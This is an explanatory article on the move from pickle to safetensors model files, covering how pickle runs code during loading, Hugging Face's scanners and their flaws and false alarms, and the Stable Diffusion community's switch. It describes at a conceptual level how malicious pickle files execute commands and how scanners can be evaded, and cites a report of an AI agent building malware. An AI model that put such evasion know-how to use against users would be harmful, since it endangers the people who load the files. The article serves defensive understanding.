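# The move from pickle to safetensors in model libraries and hubs

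## What a model file contains and why loading a pickle file can run code

Safetensors is a file format for the weights of machine-learning models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Hugging Face, which runs the Hub, the largest site for sharing trained models, released the format in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. Pickle is Python's built-in serialization tool. It writes an object in memory to a file so that a program can rebuild the object later. PyTorch, the main library for building neural networks, saves models with pickle by default, and most people who shared PyTorch models before 2022 shared pickle files. A pickle file consists of instructions, which can run any code on the machine that loads the file. A safetensors file holds only numbers and a text header that describes them.

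By April 2026, safetensors had become the default format for distributing models on the Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Pickle is still in use, though. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL*, a study of pickle security on the Hub, that monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising in March 2025.

### Tensors, state dicts and checkpoints

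A neural network consists of code and numbers. The code specifies the network's operations and their order, and training produces the numbers. Libraries store the numbers in tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays. *Loading Torch Model Details* describes the weights file of a Llama language model step by step. The file contains 291 tensors, the first of which has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 525 million numbers. At two bytes each, those numbers take up just over a gigabyte.

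Each tensor needs a name so that the code can put it in the right place. PyTorch therefore gathers a model's tensors in a state dict, a dictionary that maps names to tensors. The toy two-layer network in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) has a state dict with four entries: `l0.weight`, `l0.bias`, `l1.weight` and `l1.bias`. A state dict can also include numbers that the model needs but training does not adjust directly, such as running averages.

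A state dict contains no model code. Someone who receives one must get the code elsewhere, use it to build an untrained network, and then copy in the saved tensors. PyTorch recommends this method for compatibility, but its `torch.save` function also accepts a whole model object or nearly any other Python object, and some people have saved those instead.

A checkpoint is a file, or a set of files, that holds a model's saved state. Training checkpoints hold the weights and other data, such as the optimizer state needed to resume a run. Pickle checkpoints usually end in `.bin`, `.pt`, `.pth`, `.ckpt` or `.pkl`, but a user can learn little about a file's contents from its extension.

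### Inside a torch.save archive

Since version 1.6.0, PyTorch has by default saved checkpoints as uncompressed ZIP archives. In each archive, the file `data.pkl` holds the pickled dictionary, with the tensors' names, their shapes, and instructions for rebuilding each tensor. The folder `data/` holds the raw numbers in files named 0, 1, 2 and so on. Two small entries record a version number and the byte order of the machine that saved the file.

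PyTorch separates structure from numbers because several tensors can share one block of memory, called a storage. If a program takes every second element of an array, PyTorch makes a second tensor that refers to the same storage with a different step, instead of copying the elements. Saving both tensors writes the storage once. Saving a slice also writes the whole storage, so in an example from PyTorch's note, saving five numbers from an array of 999 writes all 999 to the file.

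Nearly all of a large checkpoint's bytes are therefore in `data/`, and a loader treats them only as numbers. The exception is tensors on some accelerator devices, which PyTorch pickles whole. The risk comes from `data.pkl`, which is usually a tiny fraction of the archive.

### How pickle executes

Comments in Python's source code define a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine". The machine, which is part of Python, reads the program's instructions in order, each exactly once, until it reaches an instruction to stop. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic. Instructions add objects to the top of a pile, called the stack, and take them off again. Objects that the program will need again are kept in a numbered store called the memo. Whatever is on the stack at the end is the rebuilt object.

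Pickle has specific instructions for simple objects such as whole numbers and strings, and a general one for classes that programmers invent. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, a class can define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a callable (a function or a class) and a tuple of arguments. Pickle writes the callable's name and the arguments into the file. During loading, the machine finds the callable, calls it with the arguments and keeps the result.

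A pickle file stores only a callable's name, not its code. Python's developers chose this design so that programmers could fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix. Because the file lacks the code, the loader has to import whatever the name refers to.

An ordered dictionary, which keeps its entries in the order of their insertion, makes a harmless example. The Llama file contains instructions to build an empty one, and leaving aside the bookkeeping with the memo, there are three:

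| Instruction | What the machine does | On the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the text `collections` and `OrderedDict` | Imports the module `collections` and fetches the class `OrderedDict` | The class |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty tuple, meaning "no arguments" | The class and the empty tuple |
| REDUCE | Takes the tuple off, calls the class with it, and puts the result in the class's place | An empty ordered dictionary |

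The loader rebuilds tensors in the same way. The file contains the name of a PyTorch function, `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, followed by its arguments: a reference to the storage in `data/0`, a starting position of zero, the shape, the step sizes, a true-or-false flag, and the empty ordered dictionary from the table. Another REDUCE then calls the function and puts the first tensor on the stack. The loader does this for all 291 tensors, so even an ordinary weights file triggers hundreds of function calls as it loads, and a loader that refused every call could not open it.

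REDUCE can call any function, not only those that build dictionaries or tensors. By default, Python imports any class or function named in the pickle, and its standard library includes functions that run operating-system commands. Someone who writes the instructions by hand can replace `OrderedDict` with the name of such a function and choose its arguments. The loader will then call it with all the rights of the person who opened the file. The pickle machine's lack of loops and conditions is no protection, because the function it calls can use both. Inspecting the result doesn't help either, because the call happens before the user's program receives anything, and the remaining instructions may still build a working model.

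Loading tensors does not require the ability to import arbitrary Python functions. *Loading Torch Model Details* describes a reader written in Go, which cannot import Python functions and instead matches each name to a Go object. It recovers the same 291 tensors. PyTorch's restricted loader, weights-only loading, does something similar in Python. According to PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, it looks names up in a fixed list that includes `OrderedDict` and the tensor-rebuilding functions. Scanners search files for names already known to be dangerous and leave the loader unchanged.

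The risk was known before 2022. Python 2.2 still had some checks on what a pickle could call. Python 2.3 removed them because, according to comments in the source code, nobody had done a sufficient security analysis and no use case justified the effort. Python's documentation now tells users to unpickle only data they trust. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about attacks through pickle to 2011 and cite researchers who found models on the Hub that stole credentials or opened a remote connection to the victim's machine.

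Pickle spread among model builders anyway because it was convenient and PyTorch used it. Hugging Face says the risk was acceptable while the field was young, but no longer was once open sharing became central to the field. That seems fair, since a researcher who gets a file from a colleague has much more reason to trust it than a stranger who downloads the same file from a public site.

### The safetensors layout

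A safetensors file has three parts, which Hugging Face's *safetensors* specification sets out in a few lines:

- Eight bytes give the length of the header as a whole number.
- The header follows, in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For each tensor it gives a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where the tensor's data begins and ends.
- The rest of the file is raw tensor data.

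Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* guide shows a header entry from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The tensor `h.10.ln_1.weight` has the type F32 (four bytes per number), the shape 768, and data running from position 223,154,176 to position 223,157,248. The difference is 3,072 bytes, which is 768 times four. A program loading the file can check this before it touches the data. It never looks up a name in order to call something, because the names in the header are only labels.

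The specification also blocks several less obvious attacks. It limits the header to 100 MB so that nobody can exhaust a machine's memory with a huge piece of JSON. It forbids gaps in the data, which stops an attacker from hiding a second file inside the first. A field for free-form notes accepts only text.

Safetensors is less flexible than pickle because it cannot hold Python objects, classes or model code. Hugging Face's own comparison table marks safetensors as failing on this point and pickle as passing. The limitation matters little for a plain state dict, which consists of names and tensors. But a safetensors file cannot hold a whole model object, and the other contents of a training checkpoint have to be stored elsewhere.

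Hugging Face was not satisfied with existing formats, although the comparison's author admits to a "very personal and probably biased view". NumPy's format lacked bfloat16, the two-byte number type common in large models. Protobuf, the basis of the ONNX model format, limited files to two gigabytes. HDF5, which TensorFlow used, came closest, but its code had 210,000 lines, compared with about 400 for safetensors at the time. Safetensors also loaded faster, which gave even users who gave no thought to security a reason to switch. A program can read the header alone and fetch only the tensors it needs. With BLOOM, a model of 176 billion parameters, this cut loading onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

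The code that reads a simple format can still have bugs. *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors library by the security firm Trail of Bits, found, among other things, that the code did not check tensor positions against the total size of the data and that its size calculations could overflow. Maintainers can fix bugs like these, whereas pickle's ability to call functions is part of its design.

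Safetensors also protects only the weights file. A model repository on the Hub may contain configuration files and Python code as well. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. Diffusers has a setting that is supposed to block code from a repository unless the user allows it. The library checked for such code early in the download, and a crafted repository could get code past the check. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped, because the code came from elsewhere in the repository. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 in May 2026.

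### New files, loaders and old files

Moving away from pickle requires changing the formats that libraries write, the formats that loaders accept, and the files already in circulation. Different people control each of these, so progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

Library maintainers can make safetensors the default save format in a single release. Users who upgrade then produce safetensors files, often without noticing. The change does not affect existing files, and it does little against attackers, who can keep publishing pickle files as long as anyone's software will open them.

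How exposed a user is depends on the loader. A program that still accepts unrestricted pickle files remains vulnerable even if every honest publisher has switched to safetensors. But refusing all pickle files cuts users off from models that exist in no other form, and they complain to maintainers when that happens.

The published files belong to whoever uploaded them, and many of those people have moved on to other work. Old pickle files also remain usable, because the meaning of a pickle instruction never changes, and Python's developers promise in source code comments that old pickles will "continue to be readable forever". Kellas and colleagues note that owners who add a safetensors version often keep the pickle file for older software, so a program that looks for the pickle file will still find it.

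### Timeline

- **22 September 2022:** Hugging Face publishes version 0.0.1 of the safetensors package, according to the release list in CERN's package index.
- **Autumn 2022:** PyTorch 1.13 introduces weights-only loading as an option.
- **March 2023:** Trail of Bits reviews the safetensors library.
- **August 2023:** GGUF appears, another format without pickle, designed for loading and running large language models quickly.
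- **Winter 2024–25:** PyTorch 2.6 makes weights-only loading the default.
- **8 April 2026:** Safetensors joins the PyTorch Foundation, and Hugging Face says it is working with the PyTorch team on using the format inside PyTorch itself.
- **July 2026:** PyTorch 2.13 can open safetensors files with its ordinary load function, a feature that PyTorch (2026) still labels unstable.
- **2 September 2026:** PyTorch 2.14 extends the weights-only mode to the Python objects that machines send one another during distributed training, as PyTorch (2026) announced.

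## Scanning pickle files on Hugging Face

Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, said in *Security concerns rise as Hugging Face hosts malicious AI models* that the company has scanned uploaded model files for unsafe code since November 2021. The scanning began ten months before the first release of safetensors. It requires no action from the people who publish or load a file, so Hugging Face could check old pickle files without breaking anyone's software.

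### How the scan works

A pickle file stores only the names of callables, so an attacker has to use functions that already exist on the victim's machine, and the scan looks for those names. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the scanner lists the file's instructions with `pickletools`, a standard Python module that reads a pickle without executing it. The scanner then collects the names imported by instructions such as GLOBAL.

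For the Llama file in the previous section, the collection would include `OrderedDict` and `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, both harmless. Hugging Face's documentation also includes a doctored file that holds one sentence of text and an extra instruction to print a message. The sentence still loads normally, but the file now refers to `exec`, a built-in function that runs any Python code it receives as text, which a file of weights doesn't need.

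The Hub then compares the names with lists, using an open-source tool called picklescan. According to *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of pickle scanners, picklescan has both an allowlist and a denylist. It raises no alarm for callables on the allowlist, treats those on the denylist as dangerous, and treats those on neither list as suspicious. Many callables are on neither list, since anyone can write a Python package with new ones. The Hub shows the names beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious, so that a user who knows Python can judge them directly.

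Function names are weak evidence of what a file does, because the scan doesn't compare arguments and the same function can be harmless with one argument and destructive with another. Hugging Face warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, and that it does not audit Python packages. On the same page, it proposes a stricter scheme in which a separate file would list the permitted callables and the Hub would flag any model that referenced a callable not on the list.

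### Labels, warnings and removals

Qin and colleagues examined the Hub's labels for pickle files in 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a valid scan result, the Hub labeled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 pickle files had no valid result.

Users would therefore see "caution" on about a third of the scanned files. The most popular of these, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, had 1.5 million downloads a month. It is hard to see how users should act on the label, since avoiding a third of all pickle files is a lot to ask and few people can judge an unfamiliar callable by its name.

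The Hub also scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit (a saved change to a repository) triggers this scan. Results can take a few minutes. A file with no badge may still be in the queue, or its scan may have failed. If the scan finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning. Hugging Face advises the owner to delete the file, after which the repository appears as safe again.

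The scanning process does not block downloads. In most cases Hugging Face flags a problem but leaves the model up, and people download it at their own risk, as *Some Models Pose Security Risk* puts it. Leaving the decision to users works best when they visit the model's page and look at the file list, since a script that fetches a model by name never opens that page.

Hugging Face takes models down when it learns they are malicious. In November 2026, the security firm JFrog found a new account publishing models that stole credentials. One of the models had drawn no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day.

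Companies can buy automatic blocking from security firms, but users who don't pay for it see only a label on Hugging Face. JFrog sells a proxy that blocks downloads flagged as high-risk, and Protect AI offers blocking to customers of its Guardian scanner.

### From picklescan to outside scanners

Matthieu Maitre of Microsoft started picklescan, a security scanner for pickle files. Hugging Face already had a similar internal tool and says it worked with Maitre on picklescan. Anyone can run picklescan on a local file or directly on a model on the Hub. In the example in PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, it finds one dangerous callable, `eval`, in a demonstration model named "totally-harmless-model". Other hosts also scan pickle files, including Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models.

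For its first years the Hub relied on picklescan and ClamAV, and Hugging Face acknowledged in its documentation that ClamAV did not cover pickle exploits. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since added detection for AI model files. In early 2024 Protect AI, which later supplied the Hub's first outside scanner, compared Hugging Face's results with those of its own free tool, ModelScan, on more than 400,000 models. It found 3,354 models that could run code, 1,347 of which the Hub had not marked as unsafe. Protect AI concluded that the Hub's scanning could give companies a false sense of security.

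In October 2024 Hugging Face and Protect AI became partners, and Protect AI's Guardian began scanning the whole Hub. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These figures are not counts of malware, because Guardian classes the ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe whatever the code's purpose. Protect AI's reason is that an attacker can make harmful code look innocent.

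JFrog (2025) announced its own scanner for the Hub on 4 March 2025. The company thought existing scanners flagged far too much, and built one to examine what the embedded code does. Hugging Face agrees, on its *Third-party scanner* page about the JFrog tool, that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

The most recent addition is VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) announced on 23 October 2025 that its results would appear beside files on the Hub, with a link to the full report. It was also adding support for picklescan and ModelScan to its own analysis. Several verdicts on a file can therefore rest partly on the same tools, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than agreement between independent scanners.

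### Malicious uploads on the Hub

Scans have found real attacks, though far fewer than the totals of flagged files suggest. In February 2024 JFrog reported about 100 models on the Hub that performed hidden and unwanted actions when loaded. About 95% were PyTorch models and 5% used TensorFlow Keras, a competing library, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024). *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024), which relays Ars Technica's reporting, says that most seemed to be harmless proofs of concept from researchers or curious users, that JFrog singled out ten, and that the Hub's scanning had missed all of the roughly 100.

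Later that year, a research team ran its detection system, MalHug, on a copy of the Hub maintained by the Chinese company Ant Group. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that three months of continuous scanning found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the models, 76 were various kinds of pickle files and 15 abused a feature of Keras. Kellas and colleagues also found that nearly all known malicious models on the Hub use pickle, which supports Hugging Face's decision to scan that format first.

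In January 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two models containing malicious code that the Hub had not flagged as unsafe. It reported them to Hugging Face on 20 January. Hugging Face quickly removed the models and changed picklescan to catch similar files, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. Two months later JFrog said its scanner had identified 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the Hub had recognized, a figure that DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face* repeats. JFrog made the comparison itself while launching a product.

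Qin and colleagues, by contrast, found no malicious behavior in the 706 files they inspected by hand. These were all 21 files that the Hub had labeled "unsafe" and all 685 pickle files for which it had no valid result. Their sample covers only models with more than 1,000 downloads a month, so it does not rule out attacks in obscure repositories, and a widely used model is still a safer choice than a new one.

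Download counts are an imperfect guide, however. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached first place on the Hub's trending list in May 2026 with about 244,000 downloads, which attackers had probably inflated. Its malware was in a script beside the weights. Attackers have also begun to use other model formats. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the five malicious models found among 3.27 million public repositories were all GGUF files. Even a perfect pickle scanner would not have detected the script or the GGUF files.

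### Flaws in the scanners

A scanner has to predict what a loader will do with a file. If the prediction is wrong, the file can pass the scan and still run code on the user's machine. Researchers began looking seriously for such errors in 2025. They focused mostly on picklescan because it is the Hub's own tool.

Several researchers reported flaws in picklescan in 2025. Version 0.0.23, released in March, fixed two reported by a researcher who goes by madgetr, according to the changelog at Safety CLI. On 26 August, OSV's *GHSA-9xph-j2h6-g47v* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, credited two GitHub users, FredericDT and Qhaoduoyu, with another. JFrog found three more, which version 0.0.31 fixed in September. In December, Pinji Chen of Tsinghua University's NISL lab and Guanheng Liu reported a flaw that OSV's *GHSA-cffc-mxrf-mhh4* (2025) rates as moderate.

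That makes at least seven flaws in ten months. The vulnerability list at stack.watch also has an entry for gaps in picklescan's denylist, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Version 0.0.33 closed those gaps on 26 December 2025, but the entry dates from June 2026. Someone who relied on such lists to decide when to upgrade would have run the weaker version for almost six months after the fix.

Maintainers responded quickly on the whole. The release list in piwheels' *picklescan* shows 20 versions between 26 February 2025 and 2 March 2026, when version 1.0.4 came out, which suggests that the tool is being actively repaired. It also means that a "safe" label reflects what picklescan could recognize on the day of the scan, and that a company that installed the tool but never updated it has a scanner with publicly documented flaws.

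Scanners other than picklescan also miss malicious files. Qin and colleagues built two test attacks of a new kind and tried them on three scanners. ModelScan passed both files as clean. Fickling, a scanner from Trail of Bits, could not process them because of a bug. Picklescan flagged both, but only because they named a callable it did not recognize, without determining what the files would do. None of the three could analyze seven further test files from an earlier study. Kellas and colleagues had also found that the scanners they tested missed known malicious models.

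### False alarms

JFrog examined every model that the Hub had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning in early 2025 and judged more than 96% of the warnings to be false. JFrog had a scanner to promote, but the academic researchers Qin and colleagues found an even higher error rate in a smaller, later sample, where all 21 "unsafe" labels were wrong.

Many of these alarms come from a single Python function, `getattr`, which fetches a part of an object by name. YOLO, a popular family of models that detect objects in images, uses it during loading. In JFrog's example, the file uses it to fetch the `forward` method of a class called `Detect`, which is ordinary code for running the network. `getattr` is on the denylist because an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous, so the scanner flags harmless uses too. Most of the 21 models in the later study were also YOLO models, so this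 source of false alarms persisted more than a year after JFrog described it.

Qin and colleagues also ran picklescan themselves on their 706 harmless files, and it wrongly flagged 177, or about 25%. This probably overstates the rate for ordinary uploads, because the sample consisted of files that the Hub had failed to scan or had already flagged.

JFrog counted more than 28,000 models on the Hub labelled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and argued that users respond by ignoring the label. Users of flair, a language-processing library, have also seen a warning on a harmless model. People who get used to dismissing false warnings may dismiss a real one too.

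Newer scanners try to determine how a file uses a callable. JFrog's tool extracts the embedded code, decompiles it where necessary, and checks whether the flagged function does anything harmful. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, imitates the pickle machine step by step but records each risky operation instead of performing it. It then filters out the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as rebuilding a model or doing something else. In one malicious file, the filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to two.

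On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The team that built DITTO also assembled the benchmark and included its own test attacks, so an attacker who studies the scanner may be able to evade it even though none of those 92 files did. At the same false-alarm rate, DITTO would wrongly flag about 60 of the 8,859 files that the Hub had labeled. If only a handful of those files were malicious, most of DITTO's warnings would be wrong.

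### The case for a stopgap

The main advantage of scanning over a new format is that it works on the files people already have. It can cover even abandoned checkpoints on the day the scanner goes live. A restricted loader also works on existing files, but it blocks some harmless models along with the dangerous ones, whereas a model still loads if the scanner makes a mistake. Scanning also forces attackers to do more than copy a known attack from a tutorial, and a public list of imports gives outside researchers a starting point.

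Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a denylist cannot in practice cover every dangerous import. Python's standard library is large, a typical machine has many other packages installed, and a denylist lets through whatever its maintainers have not thought of. Researchers kept finding omissions in picklescan after years of use, which supports this argument.

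Trail of Bits instead proposes an allowlist, which treats any callable not on it as suspicious. This prevents unfamiliar callables from passing unnoticed but creates more false alarms. When Qin and colleagues ran Fickling with its default list, it flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it could scan, because the list permitted only a few built-in callables and real models need many from machine-learning libraries. A longer allowlist would help, but someone has to check each new entry and update the list as the libraries change.

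In a study, researchers at the security firm Wiz used pickle to run their own code inside Hugging Face's computing systems. Hugging Face fixed the problems and responded directly to its critics, setting out three options: ban pickle, do nothing, or find a "middle ground" that allows pickle and reduces the risk. It chose the middle ground "for now" and described this approach as a burden on its engineers. It argued that many people use pickle for tests or other low-risk work and that a ban would hurt them. It also complained that other open-source projects and the large technology and security firms had contributed little to a solution.

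This is a reasonable defense of scanning as a temporary measure, but a weaker one of leaving the decision to users indefinitely, because safe files are labeled unsafe, and unsafe files safe, too often for most people to act on the labels. Hugging Face seems to accept this, since it advises against pickle in production and says that ending support is "not out of the question". Nicolas Patry, who created safetensors, urged owners in the same announcement to replace their pickle files and warned that the Hub might stop supporting them "in the near future". The Hub still accepted new pickle files in 2026.

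## The Stable Diffusion community's switch from ckpt files

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from written descriptions. Its developers released the weights in August 2022 as a pickle file with the extension `.ckpt`. Many people who downloaded it were hobbyists with no Python experience, so a list of pickle imports on a web page was of little use to them. They still changed formats early. By the end of November 2022, about two months after safetensors was first released, one of their main programs could load safetensors files.

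### Checkpoints from strangers

That program was the Stable Diffusion web UI, by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. According to *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), Windows users installed it by putting a file named `model.ckpt` in a folder and starting the program from an ordinary account rather than an administrator's. An ordinary account limits the damage a malicious checkpoint can do to the operating system, but any program on that account can still read the user's photographs and documents.

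The program's features gave users reasons to collect more files. One tab merged up to three checkpoints into one, which required opening each of them. Users could enlarge images with upscalers, separate neural networks that add detail, many of which came from third parties. People with 8 GB of graphics memory could train and share textual-inversion embeddings, small files that teach the model a new word for a style or subject.

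New checkpoints appeared almost every day, according to the YouTube tutorial *DON'T GET HACKED Using Stable Diffusion Models! DO This NOW!* Hobbyists made them with DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a particular person or object from a few pictures. The presenter explained unpickling and showed viewers how to install two pickle scanners. The developer diStyApps created a scanner with a graphical interface for Stable Diffusion users on 22 November 2022 and last changed it on 23 December, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Pickle Scanner GUI*.

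Ordinary antivirus programs added to the confusion. In the discussion *My Antivirus reacting to a Trojan trought this, False possitive?*, one user's antivirus had blocked `x4-upscaler-ema.ckpt` as a Trojan. The file was an upscaler from Stability AI, the company that backed Stable Diffusion, so this was probably a false alarm, but a hobbyist had no easy way to find out.

### The web UI's restricted unpickler

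AUTOMATIC1111's first defense was a restricted unpickler, a version of the pickle machine that refuses to import anything outside an allowlist. According to a comment in the code, it began as a script by an anonymous user of the message board /h/. It replaced PyTorch's `torch.load` throughout the program, so add-ons that called `torch.load` went through the same check. The check had four steps:

1. The program opened the checkpoint's ZIP archive and compared the names of the files inside with a fixed pattern. An archive with an unexpected file, or with more than one `data.pkl`, failed.
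2. It ran `data.pkl` through the restricted machine. For each callable in the pickle, the machine consulted an allowlist of about 20 entries, including `OrderedDict`, `_rebuild_tensor_v2` and a few NumPy types. Any other callable stopped the process.
3. Where the pickle referred to raw numbers, the machine supplied an empty storage, so the check did not have to read gigabytes of weights.
4. If nothing had gone wrong, the program opened the file again with PyTorch's original, unrestricted loader.

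A file that referred to `exec` would have failed at the second step. The fourth step is the weak point, because the protection depends on the checker and PyTorch reading the file in the same way. If an attacker found a file that the two read differently, it could pass the check and then run code without restriction. Weights-only loading avoids this problem by applying the allowlist during the load.

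The allowlist also included `ModelCheckpoint`, a class from the training library PyTorch Lightning that is not needed to generate images. Stable Diffusion checkpoints presumably contained leftovers from training, and a stricter list would have blocked those files.

Users could turn the check off with the option `--disable-safe-unpickle`. The warning itself named this option, so users saw it just when they had a suspicious file and wanted to use it. In *Error Message in Automatic WebUI*, AM1917 quoted the warning that a file "may be malicious", followed by the option for skipping the check. AM1917 found this "very strange", having followed the same routine with other models.

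The program itself caused some failures. Version 1.1.0 moved to PyTorch 2.0 except on AMD graphics cards, and an error then prevented the web UI from running on older versions of PyTorch unless the user disabled the check. Version 1.1.1 fixed this, according to AUTOMATIC in *Merge branch 'master' into dev*. Ordinary new checkpoints would also fail because an earlier pattern of permitted filenames did not include the byte-order entry that `torch.save` now writes. Version 1.10.0 updated the permitted names.

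Add-on developers had two ways around the allowlist. They could supply a function that approved extra callables for their own files, which kept most of the protection, or call the original loader under the name `unsafe_torch_load`, which removed all of it.

CodeZombie, a user who published a replacement for the unpickler by March 2023, called the original "not safe at all". CodeZombie objected to letting a model file execute anything, even from a short list, but the post gives no example of a file that got past the check. When the web UI tried to open a pickle file, the replacement looked for a safetensors file with the same name and failed if there was none. Users had to find or make the safetensors copies themselves, though CodeZombie promised to collect links to copies of popular models.

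### Safetensors in the web UI and ComfyUI

Nicolas Patry, the creator of safetensors, wrote the web UI's support for the format. In *Supporting `*.safetensors` format*, he gave safety as the reason, writing that the program could load such files "more safely than with PyTorch weights". AUTOMATIC1111 accepted the change in *Merge pull request #4930 from Narsil/allow_to_load_safetensors_file*, which added nine lines of code and removed two. The program then listed `.safetensors` files among its models and opened them with the safetensors library instead of `torch.load`.

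The web UI's list of required packages has included safetensors since 27 November 2022, so new users got the library automatically. On 3 December the installation instructions still referred only to `model.ckpt`. *Stable Diffusion web UI* now lists loading safetensors checkpoints among its features, in a line that dates from 21 January 2023.

A second contributor, Patton, had the same idea. *Label and load SD .safetensors model files* added the word "pickle" or "safetensors" to each model's name in the program's menu, which would have shown users the format when they chose a model. Patton also left a reminder in the code that safetensors could load weights quickly onto the graphics card.

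Support in the program was useful only if people could get safetensors files. Patry, who uses the name Narsil on the Hub, started with Stable Diffusion 1.4. On 22 November, Patry merged safetensors files into a personal copy of the model (Narsil, 2022, *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*). Eight days later, Patry proposed the same addition to the original repository, which belongs to CompVis, the university research group behind the model. CompVis left the request open, although the Hub showed that it could be merged without conflicts. Anyone could convert the checkpoint and publish the result elsewhere, so hobbyists did not have to wait for CompVis.

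Users could also convert files on their own computers. *Safe and Stable Ckpt2Safetensors Conversion Tool GUI*, the page of a free converter, warns that the tool has to load the `.ckpt` file first and may therefore run any code in the pickle. It recommends converting only safe models or doing the conversion online. The resulting safetensors file is clean either way, but converting a malicious checkpoint at home runs its code on the user's computer.

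ComfyUI, the other program that many of these users adopted, came after safetensors. Its users build an image-generation process by connecting boxes, called nodes, on a canvas. ComfyUI (2025) dates the first commit to 16 January 2023. An earlier version of its loader opened `.safetensors` files with the safetensors library and everything else with PyTorch. Code that called the loader could request weights-only loading for a pickle file, but this was off by default. If the user's PyTorch was too old to support it, the loader printed a warning and loaded the file unsafely.

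### Sharing sites and official files

Civitai became a major exchange for these models. Besides its pickle scans, it has a service, described in its *ModelClamScan*, that runs ClamAV on a model file. Files from Civitai are also used outside PyTorch. The examples for *ImportSafeTensors*, a Wolfram Language function, read a header and a single tensor from a Civitai download.

Arc en Ciel, a smaller site that publishes a count of its files by format, listed 15,976 safetensors files, 14 ONNX files, and no `.ckpt`, `.pt` or `.pth` files in 2026. A site for image models can evidently do without pickle. The figures are weak evidence of how quickly Civitai's collection changed, because a smaller site has far fewer old uploads and authors to deal with.

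Stability AI published files in both formats. Its upscaler file that set off the antivirus alarm was a `.ckpt`. The setup script in *Duplicate from SpacesExamples/ComfyUI* downloads one of the company's VAEs as a safetensors file. A VAE, or variational autoencoder, is the part of Stable Diffusion that turns the compressed version of an image into pixels. The same script lists two VAEs from community authors, one ending in `.vae.pt` and the other in `.ckpt`. It is unclear when Stability AI first published a safetensors file, but the company does not seem to have led the change. Patry and the web UI's contributors were working on it in November 2022, and hobbyists could convert official checkpoints without the company's help.

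### Why users switched

Patry said he wrote the code out of fear of malware, which also prompted the scanners and the video. That fear explains less about why ordinary users switched, because the restricted unpickler already blocked the simplest attacks and a checkpoint that has worked for weeks does not feel dangerous.

Users noticed the gain in speed every day. In *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, someone asked Sakabatou whether the format was simply a safety precaution. Sakabatou replied that precaution was not really the point, because switching between models in the web UI was almost three times faster, and told everyone to "forget about CKPT". The figure is one person's experience, and the gain depends on the disk and graphics card. But many users switched between checkpoints of several gigabytes while they worked, so even a smaller gain would have saved them a lot of waiting.

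The web UI got the full speed gain only later, when AUTOMATIC accepted a correction from Patry in *Merge remote-tracking branch 'Narsil/fix_safetensors_load_speed'*. The program now loaded weights straight onto the graphics card, if there was one, unless the user had specified where to load them. Patry evidently thought speed was worth more work, even though the first proposal mentioned only safety.

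Many people used the same few programs, so a change to one of them reached much of the community at once. Users then put pressure on model makers. In *Safetensors version?*, xnzakg asked one model's author for a safetensors file and linked to Patry's change in the web UI. isopods-and-millipedes asked *Why Pickle Tensors (.ckpt) instead of .SafeTensors?*, and another user replied that they were waiting too. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a model's owner received a proposed safetensors file, asked what it was for, and was told that safetensors was the default in ComfyUI, AUTOMATIC1111's web UI and most similar programs. The owner thanked the contributor and merged the file, without anyone in the discussion mentioning malware or speed.

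These are a handful of conversations, and people content with `.ckpt` had no reason to start one. Still, they suggest that compatibility with popular programs did most to persuade people who published models, while speed did more to persuade users. TechTactician's later guide for hobbyists, *Ckpt vs. Safetensors In Stable Diffusion (Differences & Safety)*, recommends converting old checkpoints for faster loading as well as safety.

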